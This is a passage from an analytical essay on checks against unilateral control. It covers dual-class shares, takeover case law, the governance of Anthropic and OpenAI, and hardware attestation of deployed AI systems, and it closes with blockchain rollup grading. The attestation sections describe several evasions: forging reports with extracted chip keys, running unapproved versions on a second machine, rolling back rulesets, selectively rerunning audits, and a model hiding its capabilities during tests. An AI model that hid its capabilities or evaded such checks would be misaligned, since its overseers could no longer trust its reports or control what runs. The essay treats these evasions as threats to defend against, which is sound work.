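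Some founders keep control by holding shares with extra votes, commonly ten each, while the public buys shares with one vote each. In a company with 10 million founder shares and 90 million ordinary shares, the founders would own 10 percent of the shares but have 52.6 percent of the votes. The equivalent in code is a key whose signature counts for more than other signatures or whose holder has a veto.

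Shares with extra votes depend on trust in particular people, so company charters commonly convert them to ordinary shares when the founder sells them. A machine-enforced contract cannot detect that someone has sold or stolen a key, and the new holder gets all the key's powers. Sun similarly got the votes of Steemit's coins by buying the company.

### What judges add

A board that can dilute any shareholder it dislikes might use this power to keep its own jobs. Delaware's Supreme Court dealt with this problem in two cases in 1985. In one of them, *Unocal v. Mesa Petroleum*, Mesa had offered $54 a share in cash for enough of the oil company Unocal to gain a majority, and risky bonds to everyone who sold later. Shareholders therefore had reason to sell quickly even if they thought the price was too low. Unocal responded by offering $72 a share for its own stock, but excluded Mesa from the offer.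 The court allowed this and set a test for later cases, under which directors must have reasonable grounds to believe that a threat exists and their response must be reasonable in relation to it.

In *Moran v. Household International*, the court upheld a pill that directors had adopted before any bidder appeared. But if a real offer came and the directors refused to cancel the pill, a court could still review that refusal under the *Unocal* test.

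Directors then tried to write pills that their successors could not cancel. Under a "dead hand" pill, only the directors who had adopted it, or successors they approved, could cancel it. In *Carmody v. Toll Brothers* (1998), a Delaware judge let a challenge to one go ahead and found several grounds on which it could be invalid. The state's Supreme Court struck down a milder version the same year in *Quickturn v. Mentor Graphics*. That pill barred a newly elected board, for its first six months, from cancelling it to favour a bidder who had supported the board's election. The court ruled that the pill took away powers that the law gives every board.

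If a contract enforced these pills, they would all work as written, including the dead hand. A purely automatic pill would dilute a rescuer's stake as readily as a thief's. Giving someone the power to cancel it restores some judgement, but nobody reviews that person's decisions. At Venus, a judge applying the *Unocal* test would probably have accepted that a majority paid from the common treasury was a threat, but could also have asked whether the developers needed a permanent power to cancel any vote.

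Code could provide a limited substitute for court review. A veto might lapse after 60 days unless a separate panel, appointed in advance, found that the proposal was a real threat and that a milder response would not be enough. An attacker would then have to capture the panel as well, though the panel would also need protection from the veto holder. The panel would lack a court's power to question witnesses or order the return of money.

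Court review has its own weaknesses. The judge in the Airgas case thought shareholders had all the information they needed to assess the offer of $70 a share, but held that precedent obliged him to let the board refuse it. The refusal turned out well for those who kept their shares, since another company agreed to pay $143 a share in 2015. That proves little about boards in general, because share prices had risen a great deal in the meantime.

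### Protection or entrenchment?

Lucian Bebchuk, John Coates and Guhan Subramanian studied hostile bids from 1996 to 2000 in *The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards* (2002). They compared companies by whether they had an effective staggered board, meaning one that a bidder could not get round by dismissing directors or adding seats. For an average target, the chances were:

| Outcome | Without effective staggering | With effective staggering |
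|---|---|---|
| Target stayed independent | 34% | 61% |
| First bidder succeeded | 34% | 14% |
| Another buyer got the company | 32% | 25% |

No bidder in the sample won control of an effectively staggered board through a shareholder vote. The researchers estimated that the defence reduced target shareholders' returns by 8 to 10 percent, because companies that stayed independent did worse than those that accepted an offer. The figures cover only companies that received hostile bids, so they leave out any bidders that staggered boards deterred.

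In *The Costs of Entrenched Boards* (2005), Bebchuk and Alma Cohen studied a wider group of listed companies from 1995 to 2002. Companies with staggered boards had lower market values relative to their assets, after adjustment for other differences. The association was stronger where the charter required the staggered board than where a bylaw did. Shareholders can repeal a bylaw on their own, but a charter amendment needs the board's agreement. The stronger association for charters fits the idea that a defence does more harm when the people it restrains cannot remove it, but companies already doing badly may also have had more reason to protect their directors.

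To separate these explanations, Martijn Cremers, Lubomir Litov and Simone Sepe followed companies as they adopted or dropped staggered boards, using data going back to 1978. In *Staggered Boards and Long-Term Firm Value, Revisited* (2017), they found no evidence that adopting a staggered board lowered a company's value. Value rose at companies that did a lot of research or depended on close relationships with customers and suppliers, perhaps because their partners could rely on the directors staying. Comparing a company with its own past controls for traits that don't change, but a board may still change its structure because it expects trouble or success.

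The effect on control is therefore much better established than the effect on value. Control matters more for an AI safety agreement, since all three studies measured benefits to shareholders and none measured harm to outsiders. Replacing approvers slowly would probably make capture harder, but whether it would improve the rules depends on who the first approvers were.

### Anthropic's founders and its Trust

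AI companies have used unequal votes to protect a stated mission from shareholders who may prefer more profit. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares:

| Class | Holder | Votes | Financial rights |
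|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of general stockholder votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects the Class T directors | No |
| E | Employees other than founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Someone who bought all of Anthropic's Class A shares would have at most 49.9 percent of the general votes, so a poison pill would be redundant. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that a majority of the founders directs the Class F share. Any four founders can therefore decide a general vote. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon's stake is also capped by contract at 12 percent.

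Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to check the company from outside. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trustees choose their own successors. They can elect and remove the Class T directors, who hold four of the seven board seats, but they cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out.

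The Trust's hold on one of those four seats is weaker than on the others. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the Trust elects three directors and nominates a fourth, who can be appointed or removed only with the consent of a board committee that the founders are expected to control. If that is right, the founders could refuse every nominee they disliked and leave the board split three to three. The chief executive broke ties under the charter in force before the listing, so an empty seat would favour the founders if the new charter keeps that rule.

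Stockholders can also change the Trust itself. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by people who helped design the Trust, describes this power as a check on the trustees. Using it requires a supermajority of stockholders, and the required share grows over time as the technology becomes more powerful and commitment matters more. A LessWrong user, loops, found no clause in the charter that let stockholders override the Trust (*Anthropic's corporate structure*, October 2026). Converting the Trust's share into ordinary stock required the Trust's own consent as well as supermajorities of several classes. Any power to override the Trust must therefore come from the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* had already concluded from an earlier charter that most of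 the stockholders' power over the Trust probably came from that agreement.

The listing seems to have moved this power towards insiders. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets the filing to mean that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. Employees would vote through their Class E shares, which Anthropic allocates almost entirely according to how much stock they have pledged to charity. Someone who has given stock away gains less personally from higher profits, although the charity still benefits from a higher share price.

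Five trustees who appoint one another could turn out to be incompetent or corrupt, so there is a good case for some way to override them. But the Trust exists to restrain the company's management, and the founders are the company's senior managers. They could remove that restraint by persuading enough of their own staff, who depend on them for their jobs, while a hostile investor would have great difficulty removing it. If an override also required the consent of outsiders, such as a public body, the trustees would remain accountable, but the people they oversee could not override them alone.

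The founders' control will eventually end. thezvi expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough of them have left. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will then become staggered, with three-year terms, although most large American companies have moved to annual elections. A buyer could then collect Class A votes and win the seats that stockholders fill, but would still need the directors the Trust picks for a majority.

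Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue to enforce that duty, and in a listed company they must together own at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A person harmed by an unsafe model could sue over the harm but not over how the directors balanced these interests.

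### The OpenAI Foundation

In October 2025 OpenAI reorganized its business as OpenAI Group, also a public benefit corporation. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that had controlled the business, received about 26 percent of the shares and the right to appoint all of the Group's directors and replace them at any time. The owners of the other 74 percent therefore cannot vote in a board of their own.

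The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, had investigated the plan and obtained further commitments in return for not opposing it. On questions of safety and security, the Group's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the Foundation's board can require safety measures and halt the release of a model, and the power to halt a release resembles that of a veto holder.

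When the reorganization took effect, every director of the Foundation except Zico Kolter, who chaired the safety committee, was also a director of the Group. The commitments gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors who were not also on the Group's board. Even then, most of the people deciding whether to replace the Group's directors could be judging themselves. A second board adds little protection when it has the same members as the first, just as a second key adds little when both are kept on one computer.

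OpenAI's history also shows that a formal right can be worth little when the board needs the cooperation of the people it governs. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Enforcing the dismissal through software, by cancelling Altman's access at once, would not have made the employees stay.

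The commitments of October 2025 can be amended. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify them should its structure make a stock market listing difficult. That request would go to elected officials, who have no shares to sell and whom voters can replace. A machine-enforced agreement could give a public official the same role by requiring their signature for any change to the protections. The official could still yield to political pressure, and a successor might hold different views about AI.

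## Proving which version a deployed AI system runs

In the early hours of 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. A system prompt is the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. After the change, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said the change violated its policies and that whoever made it had bypassed the company's review of prompt changes. According to The Decoder, xAI had blamed a former OpenAI employee for a similar change in February.

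Nobody had to amend xAI's policies to do this. An AI agreement between several parties could fail in the same way. Even if nine approvers sign a specification and wait out a long delay, an operator who can run a different version doesn't need to capture the amendment procedure. The problem is much smaller on a blockchain, where many computers run each contract and reject results that don't follow from its code. An AI system usually runs on one operator's machines, and outsiders see only its answers.

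xAI restored the old prompt and announced three remedies, which Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists. It would publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

Publishing a prompt lets people criticize it but does not prove that Grok uses it. After Grok later made antisemitic remarks, xAI blamed a prompt that told it not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Willison points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this text was missing from the prompts xAI had published. xAI updated the public copy by hand, and he recommended automatic updates, which would prevent oversights but leave xAI in control of both the published prompt and the one Grok uses.

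Asking the chatbot is no more reliable. Willison describes a screenshot that seemed to show the prompt of Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version, but the model may have searched for the ordinary Grok 4 prompt and repeated it.

### Remote attestation

Outsiders need evidence that does not depend on the operator's word. Some processors can provide it through a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose contents even the machine's operating system cannot read or secretly alter. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain how one chipmaker's version works, and *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes the same method for an AI system that helps to assess grant applications. If a regulator wanted to check the software of the proposed DNA machine, the steps would be:

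1. When the software starts, a secure part of the processor computes a hash of it. This hash is the measurement.
2. The regulator sends the machine a random number that it has never used before.
3. The processor puts the measurement and the number into a report and signs it. The signing key derives from microscopic fuses that the manufacturer set in the chip, and the operator cannot read it.
4. The regulator checks the signature against the chipmaker's certificates, checks the number, and compares the measurement with the hash that the approvers signed.

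The fresh number prevents the operator from sending a report it saved before changing the software.

A measurement taken at start-up covers only what the machine has loaded by then, and an operator could change a prompt later without restarting anything. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes two existing ways to handle later changes. The operating system can hash each file when a program opens it and add the hash to a register that accepts additions but no deletions. Or the measured software can hold a list of permitted components and refuse to start any others. For an AI system, the list would have to include the model's weights, the system prompt, any filters on its answers, and the code that connects them.

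The operator could also pass the check and then install different software. To prevent this, the measured software can create an encryption key inside the protected area and include the public half in the signed report. Users then encrypt their requests with that public key, and software installed later cannot read them.

These checks don't cover a second machine that the operator never submits. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a companion to Aarne and Petrie's work on AI chips, notes that trusted hardware makes records of computing harder to falsify but doesn't stop a developer from running other software elsewhere. Attestation therefore works best when someone can refuse to deal with an unattested machine. For example, a chemical supplier could sell DNA ingredients only to operators whose machines pass. Petrie and colleagues suggest encrypting a model's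 weights so that only specified devices can decrypt them. This would prevent copying an approved model to an unapproved machine, but a developer could still train a different model on ordinary chips.

### A public log of approved versions

Whoever checks a measurement needs a list of acceptable hashes. If the operator supplied the list privately, it could quietly add a version for one customer. A transparency log prevents this by making the list public and letting people add entries but not remove them.

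Apple has used such a log since 2024 for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company publishes the measurement of every version it puts into service. Before sending a request, the phone automatically checks that the server's attested measurement is in the log and encrypts the request so that only servers that passed the check can read it. Researchers can download the software and compare it with the log, and Apple pays them for important findings.

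Apple promises to publish each version's software within 90 days of logging it, or sooner in some cases. A version could therefore handle requests for weeks before outsiders could inspect it. The parties to an AI agreement would do better to publish the software first and only then start the waiting period. They should also keep their own copies of the log and compare them, since whoever runs the log could show different lists to different people.

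A log makes a change visible, but it does not show that anyone besides the operator agreed to it. In 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, but according to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, its devices still trust only software that Apple has approved. That is reasonable for a company's own product, but in a shared agreement the log would have to reject any entry without the required signatures.

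### How an old version survives

The log contains earlier approved versions as well as the current one. Suppose the approvers of a ruleset for AI chips replace version 7 with a stricter version 8. Both versions have valid signatures, and Aarne and Petrie describe several ways a chip owner could keep using version 7.

The simplest attack is rollback, in which the owner installs version 8, lets the chip attest to it, and then reinstalls version 7. Many chips have secure boot, a check that lets them start only with signed software, but version 7 passes because its signatures are genuine. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes the usual defence, a counter inside the chip that stores the lowest permitted version number and can only go up. Once the counter reaches 8, the chip rejects version 7. The drawback is that if version 8 has a serious fault, the approvers would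 have to sign the old code again as version 9 before anyone could return to it.

Rollback protection doesn't help if the owner never installs version 8. A state could wait until all the others had installed it and then be the only one able to do what version 8 forbids. An expiry date limits this advantage. If version 7 lasts 90 days and version 8 appears on day 20, the state gains at most 70 days. A shorter lifetime would reduce the gain, but every owner would depend more often on the approvers signing in time. Expiry also requires a clock that the owner can't tamper with, because a chip whose clock has stopped would accept version 7 forever.

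Approvers who can extend an old version could help the owner evade the expiry date by signing version 8 in public and an extension of version 7 in secret. A chip that receives only the extension cannot detect that version 8 exists.

The numbered signing devices that Aarne and Petrie suggest could prevent or expose an approver's attempt to secretly extend an old version. Suppose the approver's last known signature was number 39. If it signs version 8 as number 40 and then tries to extend version 7, the device blocks the signature because the two would conflict. If it secretly signs an extension as number 40 first, its signature on a later update is number 41, and the other parties can demand to see number 40. The parties could also program the chips to accept an extension only with proof that it is in the public log.

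Nobody can ask for a report from a chip that its owner has falsely declared lost. Such chips would stop working when their ruleset expired, unless corrupt approvers supplied an extension. Aarne and Petrie therefore want an international body to register relevant chips and data centres, shipments to use tamper-evident packaging, and intelligence agencies to look for violations. A state that lost unusually many chips might have to accept an inspection.

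### What a matching hash does not show

If every check succeeds, the regulator knows that the DNA machine has loaded the approved code and weights, but not that the machine will refuse dangerous orders. Asad and colleagues point out that a chip will correctly report the hash of software with a hidden back door. The regulator learns about the back door only if someone has examined the software. Even examining a neural network may not be enough, because nobody can reliably predict a model's behaviour by reading its weights.

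A verifier's certificate would have to connect the hash to the specification. It would need to contain:

- the hash of the system that the verifier examined, including its weights and prompt
- the hashes of the specification, the world model and the set of permissible values
- the hash of the verifier itself
- the result, such as a proven upper limit on the risk.

The regulator would compare the system's hash with the measurement from the running machine, and the other hashes with the latest approved versions. Without the specification's hash, an operator could present a valid certificate for an older, looser rule.

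Imamura proposes a way to produce such certificates for software that its owner wants to keep secret:

1. A build program in a trusted execution environment turns the secret source code into a finished program. The hardware signs a statement that links the hashes of the two.
2. An audit program, also in a trusted execution environment, examines the same source code. The hardware signs a statement that links the source code's hash to the results.
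3. The deployed machine attests to the hash of the program it is running.
4. The regulator checks that both statements refer to the same source code and build settings, and that the finished program is the one on the machine.

The owner reveals neither the source code nor the finished program. The build and audit programs must be open to inspection, because a corrupt one could certify anything. For model weights, the audit program can examine the file without the build step.

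Imamura's prototype ran an existing tool that checks Python code for security faults, which is far easier than proving how a large model behaves. A certificate's value also depends on the kind of audit, since a formal proof establishes much more than random tests that found no failure.

Developers could also run an audit repeatedly and show only the favourable results. If an unsafe system has a 5 percent chance of passing a randomized test, it has a 64 percent chance of passing at least one of 20 independent attempts. Imamura recommends that those who rely on certificates specify the audit in advance. They could also require the audit program to log every attempt.

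A model might also have been trained to hide what it can do. Petrie and colleagues regard designing tests that withstand this deception as a very difficult open problem. Hardware can prove that a test took place and that nobody altered the score, but the score can still be misleading if the model hid its abilities during the test.

### Attested audits and their cost

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that runs safety tests on a language model without revealing the model to the auditor or the test questions to the developer. The hardware signs a statement that links the hashes of the model, the test code and the test questions to the score, and the statement goes into a public log. When a user later sends a question, the answer comes with a signed statement that the audited model produced it.

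The researchers tried this with Llama 3.1, a fairly small open model, and 500 prompts from each of three tests. Their protected environment ran on ordinary processors, not the graphics chips that normally run AI models, and had little memory, so they compressed the model. The compressed model's accuracy on a general knowledge test was 51.4 percent, compared with 58.9 percent for the uncompressed model. The system can prove that one model is a compressed copy of the other, but not that they are equally safe. An agreement should therefore require an audit of the version that people use.

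Processing 100,000 tokens (word fragments) cost $5.80 in the protected environment, $2.61 on the same kind of processor without protection, and 12 cents on a graphics chip. The protected version was therefore about 48 times as expensive as normal use on a graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues give a figure of 21.7 in their summary, but by their own prices this is the ratio between the unprotected processor and the graphics chip. They expected that graphics chips with built-in protection could reduce the overhead to about five times.

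Later measurements on such chips suggest that protection itself is much cheaper than that. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured the cost on Nvidia's H100 chip, and Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, on the newer B200:

| Task | Chip | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Running a model | H100 | 4–8% |
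| Running a model, well-configured software | B200 | 1–3% |
| Running a model, standard software | B200 | 30–40% |
| Training a model on eight chips | B200 | 10–13% |

The delay comes from encrypting the traffic between the chips and the rest of the machine. The chips themselves calculate as fast as before. When Asad and Grunseid sent 181 separate instructions to a B200 chip for each step of a simulated model, each step took 2.4 times as long with protection as without. When they bundled the instructions, the difference fell to 4 percent. They work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in showing a small slowdown, and they did not measure how long attestation takes. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes a system that adds attestation to a protected H200 chip and reports no further slowdown while the model was running.

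Proving anything substantial about an AI model's behaviour and protecting the hardware from its owner are much harder than paying for attestation. At these prices, cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

### When the operator owns the hardware

Chipmakers designed trusted execution environments mainly for customers who rent computers in someone else's data centre. Asad and colleagues explain that these customers don't have to trust the data centre's software or most of its staff, but they must trust the company that houses the machines not to attack the chips physically. Under an AI agreement, that company may be the party whose compliance is in doubt.

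In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published the TEE.fail attack. They extracted the secret keys used to sign attestation reports, using cheap electronics and physical access to a server. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports that the attack defeats the latest protections from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. According to SC Media, Intel and AMD did not plan to issue a fix. Asad and colleagues note that the chipmakers never promised to prevent such attacks, although AMD has added a start-up check against a related attack.

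An operator who extracted the signing key could sign a report for the approved version while running something else. The signature would be genuine, so the regulator could not detect the fraud from the report. Attestation is still useful against a rogue employee who can change a prompt but can't get into the server room. At xAI, outsiders could have used it to detect the changed prompt if they had known the hash of the approved one.

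One remedy, which Imamura recommends, is to have a neutral host run the machines. The regulator then has to know that a report comes from one of the host's machines. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes an attacker who runs the software on a machine at home and passes that machine off as one that a trusted organization manages. It proposes that the organization endorse its own machines, so that a chipmaker's signature is no longer enough. But few governments would let a foreign host run their most advanced AI systems, and the host could switch those systems off.

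The parties could also require signatures from chips made by two different companies. Apple does something similar in Google's data centres, where the attestation of the most sensitive components relies on at least two independent suppliers. This protects against one supplier's mistake or dishonesty, but less well against a technique like TEE.fail, which works on several makers' chips.

If the operator keeps the machines, the parties have to protect them physically. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers tamper-proof enclosures, and seals and cameras like those inspectors use for nuclear material. According to the paper, today's trusted hardware may be good enough for regulation within one country, where a large effort to defeat it would be hard to hide, but it is probably not good enough against a sophisticated state with unrestricted access.

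Inspectors would also have to look for chips tampered with during manufacture. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing a random one in 1,000 finished devices. This would have about a 63 percent chance of catching at least one device from a compromised batch of 1,000, but only about a 10 percent chance with a batch of 100. Sampling therefore offers some protection against a state that wants to train a large forbidden model, which takes many chips. It offers almost none to the parties to the DNA machine, who would have to inspect every controller because a single compromised one would be enough to make a pathogen.

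## Grading how much unilateral power remains

Attestation can prove that a machine runs the approved version, but it doesn't show who could approve a different version tomorrow. Labels such as "decentralized" don't show this either. A "data availability committee" is supposed to be several independent parties who keep the data that users need to prove what they own, but Kiepuszewski complains in *Real state of L2s* that projects use the name for arrangements as weak as one server in somebody's basement. "Governed by vote" is no more informative, since it described Steem both before and after Justin Sun replaced the witnesses.

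A useful grade would cover each part of a system separately and record who can change it, how fast, and with whose consent. The most developed attempt is L2BEAT's grading of rollups. Rollups are networks, such as OP Mainnet, that report their results to Ethereum and keep users' deposits in contracts there. A proof system checks the reports. In an optimistic rollup, a report stands unless someone proves it wrong during a challenge period, while other rollups attach a mathematical proof to each report. The contracts are usually upgradeable, so whoever controls the upgrades can also replace the proof system.

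### L2BEAT's three stages

L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* sets these requirements:

| | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can override the proof system | No limit | At least 75% of a security council | The council, only for errors detected on the blockchain |
| Time to leave before other upgrades | None required | 7 days | 30 days, even if a DAO approved the upgrade |
| Who can challenge a false report | At least five outsiders | Anyone, or a list that includes the council | Anyone |

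Even to qualify for Stage 0, a project must call itself a rollup, have a proper proof system, post its results and the underlying data on Ethereum, and publish software that can reconstruct everyone's balances from that data.

At Stage 1, the council needs at least eight members, who must disclose their identities or pseudonyms. L2BEAT counts all the keys of one organization as one member. Suppose a council requires nine of 12 signatures, and one company holds four of the keys. L2BEAT would count nine members, and the company plus five others, or 67 percent of members, could reach the threshold. The council would therefore fail the 75 percent test, even though nine of 12 signatures is 75 percent.

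At Stage 2, the council may act at once if an error is detected on the blockchain, such as two valid proofs that contradict each other.

### Why L2BEAT rewrote Stage 1

Until 2025, Stage 1 required that users could leave without the help of "permissioned operators", but nobody had defined the term, so it was unclear whether a security council counted as one. In January 2025 L2BEAT proposed a stricter principle, which took effect after six months' notice. Under this principle, compromising at least 75 percent of the council must be the only way, apart from bugs, to block withdrawals indefinitely or force through a false one.

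The reason was the attack on OP Mainnet described earlier, in which four bribed council members could let a theft through by refusing to sign. ZKsync Era had a similar weakness. An administrator could install a filter that blocked chosen users' transactions, and only a large majority of the council could remove it, so a few bribed members could keep it in place.

One remedy is to let a small minority of the council restore access. If any three of 12 members can do so, an attacker has to stop ten of them. Starknet, a rollup that uses mathematical proofs, adopted this arrangement. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update*, from late 2025, questions whether it would work. Producing Starknet's proofs takes substantial equipment, the ordinary operator could submit its own update first, and nobody had specified how a blocked user would contact the council. L2BEAT also noticed that some projects were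 relying on council minorities and losing interest in better proof systems. It proposed that Stage 1 guarantees should hold even if the council disappeared. *Feedback and Counterproposal on L2Beat's Stage 1 Requirements Proposed Update*, posted on Starknet's forum, objects that this requirement belongs in Stage 2 and suggests moving the current Stage 2 requirements to a new Stage 3.

In February 2026, L2BEAT's *New Stage 1 requirements for L2 proving systems* added a duty to publish source code so that anyone can regenerate the proof checkers and compare them with the deployed ones. Lighter, a rollup holding about a billion dollars, would not meet this requirement because it had not published the source code of one of its checkers.

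L2BEAT also relaxed a requirement in April, when its *Stage 1 update* cut the minimum challenge period for Stage 1 from seven days to five. Stage 2 still requires seven. The original seven days included six for Ethereum's users to organize a new version of the network if a majority of its validators were suppressing challenges, and one for the challenge itself. L2BEAT decided that Stage 1 need not guard against such an extreme attack, since it already lets a council upgrade the contracts instantly. The five-day minimum allows one day to outbid someone who pays validators to leave out a challenge, and four days to recover from a network failure.

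Arbitrum One, one of the largest rollups, had a challenge period of six days and eight hours because of a configuration error. L2BEAT let it keep Stage 1 while discussing the reduction. This did little harm if five days are enough, but a grader that makes allowances for a large project gives smaller ones a reason to doubt its neutrality.

The word "indefinitely" in the revised principle also sets no limit on temporary blocks, and L2BEAT's *Stages edge cases* lists their maximum length as an open question. The standard software for OP Mainnet and related networks lets a pause on withdrawals last three months, and someone could block withdrawals for six months by using a network-wide pause and a local one in turn.

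### How many rollups hold each grade

L2BEAT's April 2026 update lists five optimistic rollups at Stage 1: Arbitrum One, Base, OP Mainnet, Ink and Unichain. Starknet also met the Stage 1 requirements in late 2025. Seidl (2026) writes in *Which Ethereum L2s are Stage 1 or Stage 2 rollups?* that only a handful of networks have reached Stage 1 and very few have reached Stage 2.

By value, however, the five optimistic rollups made up 88 percent of the total on 24 October 2026. They held $27.3 billion of the $30.9 billion in 22 rollups, according to L2BEAT's *Value Secured*. Most of the money is therefore in systems where a council can still rewrite the rules at once, but only if at least three quarters of its members agree.

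Projects care about the grade. Arbitrum's members voted to change their council after L2BEAT tightened its rules, and Arbitrum DAO's *Constitutional AIP* states that the purpose was to keep the Stage 1 grade. Optimism's *Stage 1 Roles and Requirements* makes L2BEAT's definition of Stage 1 part of the technical specification for its networks.

### When should people be able to override the machine?

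Stage 2 leaves the least power in anyone's hands, but removing the council also removes the people who could correct a faulty proof system. Buterin (2025), in *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense*, models this trade-off. He gives each council member an independent 10 percent chance of being "broken", which means that the member would both sign something harmful and fail to sign a repair. Let *q* be the probability that the proof system fails. The three stages then fail as follows:

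- At Stage 0, four of seven members can overrule the proof system, so its quality doesn't matter. The chance that at least four are broken is 0.2728 percent.
- At Stage 1, overruling it takes six of eight. The chance that at least six are broken and force a wrong result is 0.0023 percent. If the proof system fails, three broken members are enough to prevent a correction, and the chance of that is 3.809 percent. The total is 0.03809*q* + 0.0000234.
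- At Stage 2, nobody can overrule the proof system, so the chance of failure is simply *q*.

| Proof system fails | Stage 0 fails | Stage 1 fails | Stage 2 fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.27% | 0.38% | 10% |
| 1% | 0.27% | 0.040% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 0.0062% | 0.1% |
| 0.001% | 0.27% | 0.0024% | 0.001% |

Stages 0 and 1 are equally safe when

0.002728 = 0.03809*q* + 0.0000234, so *q* = 7.1 percent.

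Stages 1 and 2 are equally safe when

*q* = 0.03809*q* + 0.0000234, so *q* = 0.0024 percent.

A majority override is therefore safest only if the proof system fails more than about 7 percent of the time, and having no override is safest only if the system fails less than about once in 41,000 times. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is that low would take about 123,000 independent trials without a failure.

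Buterin warns that council members are not really independent, because they may collude or be compromised by the same attack. He thinks this makes both Stage 1 and Stage 2 more attractive than the model suggests. For Stage 2, a shared weakness with a 0.1 percent chance of breaking the whole council would raise the lower break-even point from 0.0024 to about 0.11 percent.

The same shared weakness hardly affects the choice between Stages 0 and 1, since it would defeat both councils. In that comparison, Stage 1 benefits from a requirement in Buterin's definition that at least three of the eight council members come from outside the main organization. Suppose a break-in at the company corrupts all its members on the council. If the company has four of the seven seats at Stage 0, the attacker controls the rollup. If it has five of the eight at Stage 1, the attacker still needs one of the three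 outsiders, and the chance that at least one is compromised is 27 percent. Even without an outsider, however, the attacker could block any repair.

The model also assumes a single proof system. Buterin would prefer several independent ones, with the council breaking ties when they disagree. If two systems each failed 1 percent of the time, independently, both would fail at once only 0.01 percent of the time.

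He concludes that Stage 0 is almost never justified. The main argument for it is that getting six of eight members to sign an urgent repair may take too long, and his answer is to let any single member delay withdrawals for a week or two. But he also thinks it is a mistake to rush to Stage 2 at the expense of work on the proof system.

### Who holds the upgrade keys?

Based on Ebrahimi and colleagues' figures, Ethereum had about 2.3 million upgradeable contracts in September 2022. The address that can upgrade a contract is often easy to find, because a standard they describe reserves a fixed place for it in a proxy's storage. It is harder to find out who controls that address.

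*Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (Ishmaev, Anceaume and colleagues, 2025) examined 129 projects using L2BEAT's data. About 86 percent allowed instant upgrades that gave users no time to leave. In about half, the party that submits results to Ethereum could freeze withdrawals. Foundations and DAOs usually hold the upgrade keys through multisignatures or security councils, while the company behind the project typically runs the production system. The paper also collected incidents from 2022 to 2025, which were mostly interruptions in transaction processing.

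The 86 percent figure measures how fast someone could change the rules but not how many people would have to agree, so it doesn't distinguish one person with a key from a council that needs nine signatures. It also isn't an independent check on L2BEAT, because the study used L2BEAT's data.

Pseudonyms make consent hard to measure even when the number of signatures is public. *Arbitrum Security Council Recommendations*, a review of a council that safeguards more than $14 billion, proposes allowing at most three pseudonymous members. One person secretly holding all three seats could not block an emergency action alone, because blocking takes four of the 12 members.

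### Other grades and a legal test

Before launching the stages, L2BEAT conceded in its *Rollup maturity ranking proposal* that any ranking is "linear, not multi-faceted", though a project might be excellent in one respect and poor in another. Bitcoin Layers, which assesses networks built on Bitcoin, uses separate ratings instead of a single number. *Proposal for updated Bitcoin Layers risk framework* (janusz, 2024) describes ratings of high, medium or low risk for four things: whether users can leave without anyone's help, whether the data is available, who produces blocks and who validates the results.

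Other rating schemes include factors unrelated to control. The analytics site growthepie, where Seidl works, considers a network's age and size. In May 2026 it put Unichain in its lowest category, although L2BEAT rated the network Stage 1. Growthepie's approach is useful to someone looking for an established network, but it could mislead someone who wants to know who can take their money. *Ethereum Settlement Score (ESS)* proposes measuring how much of a network's business actually relies on Ethereum's security, on the grounds that L2BEAT's ratings describe theoretical properties.

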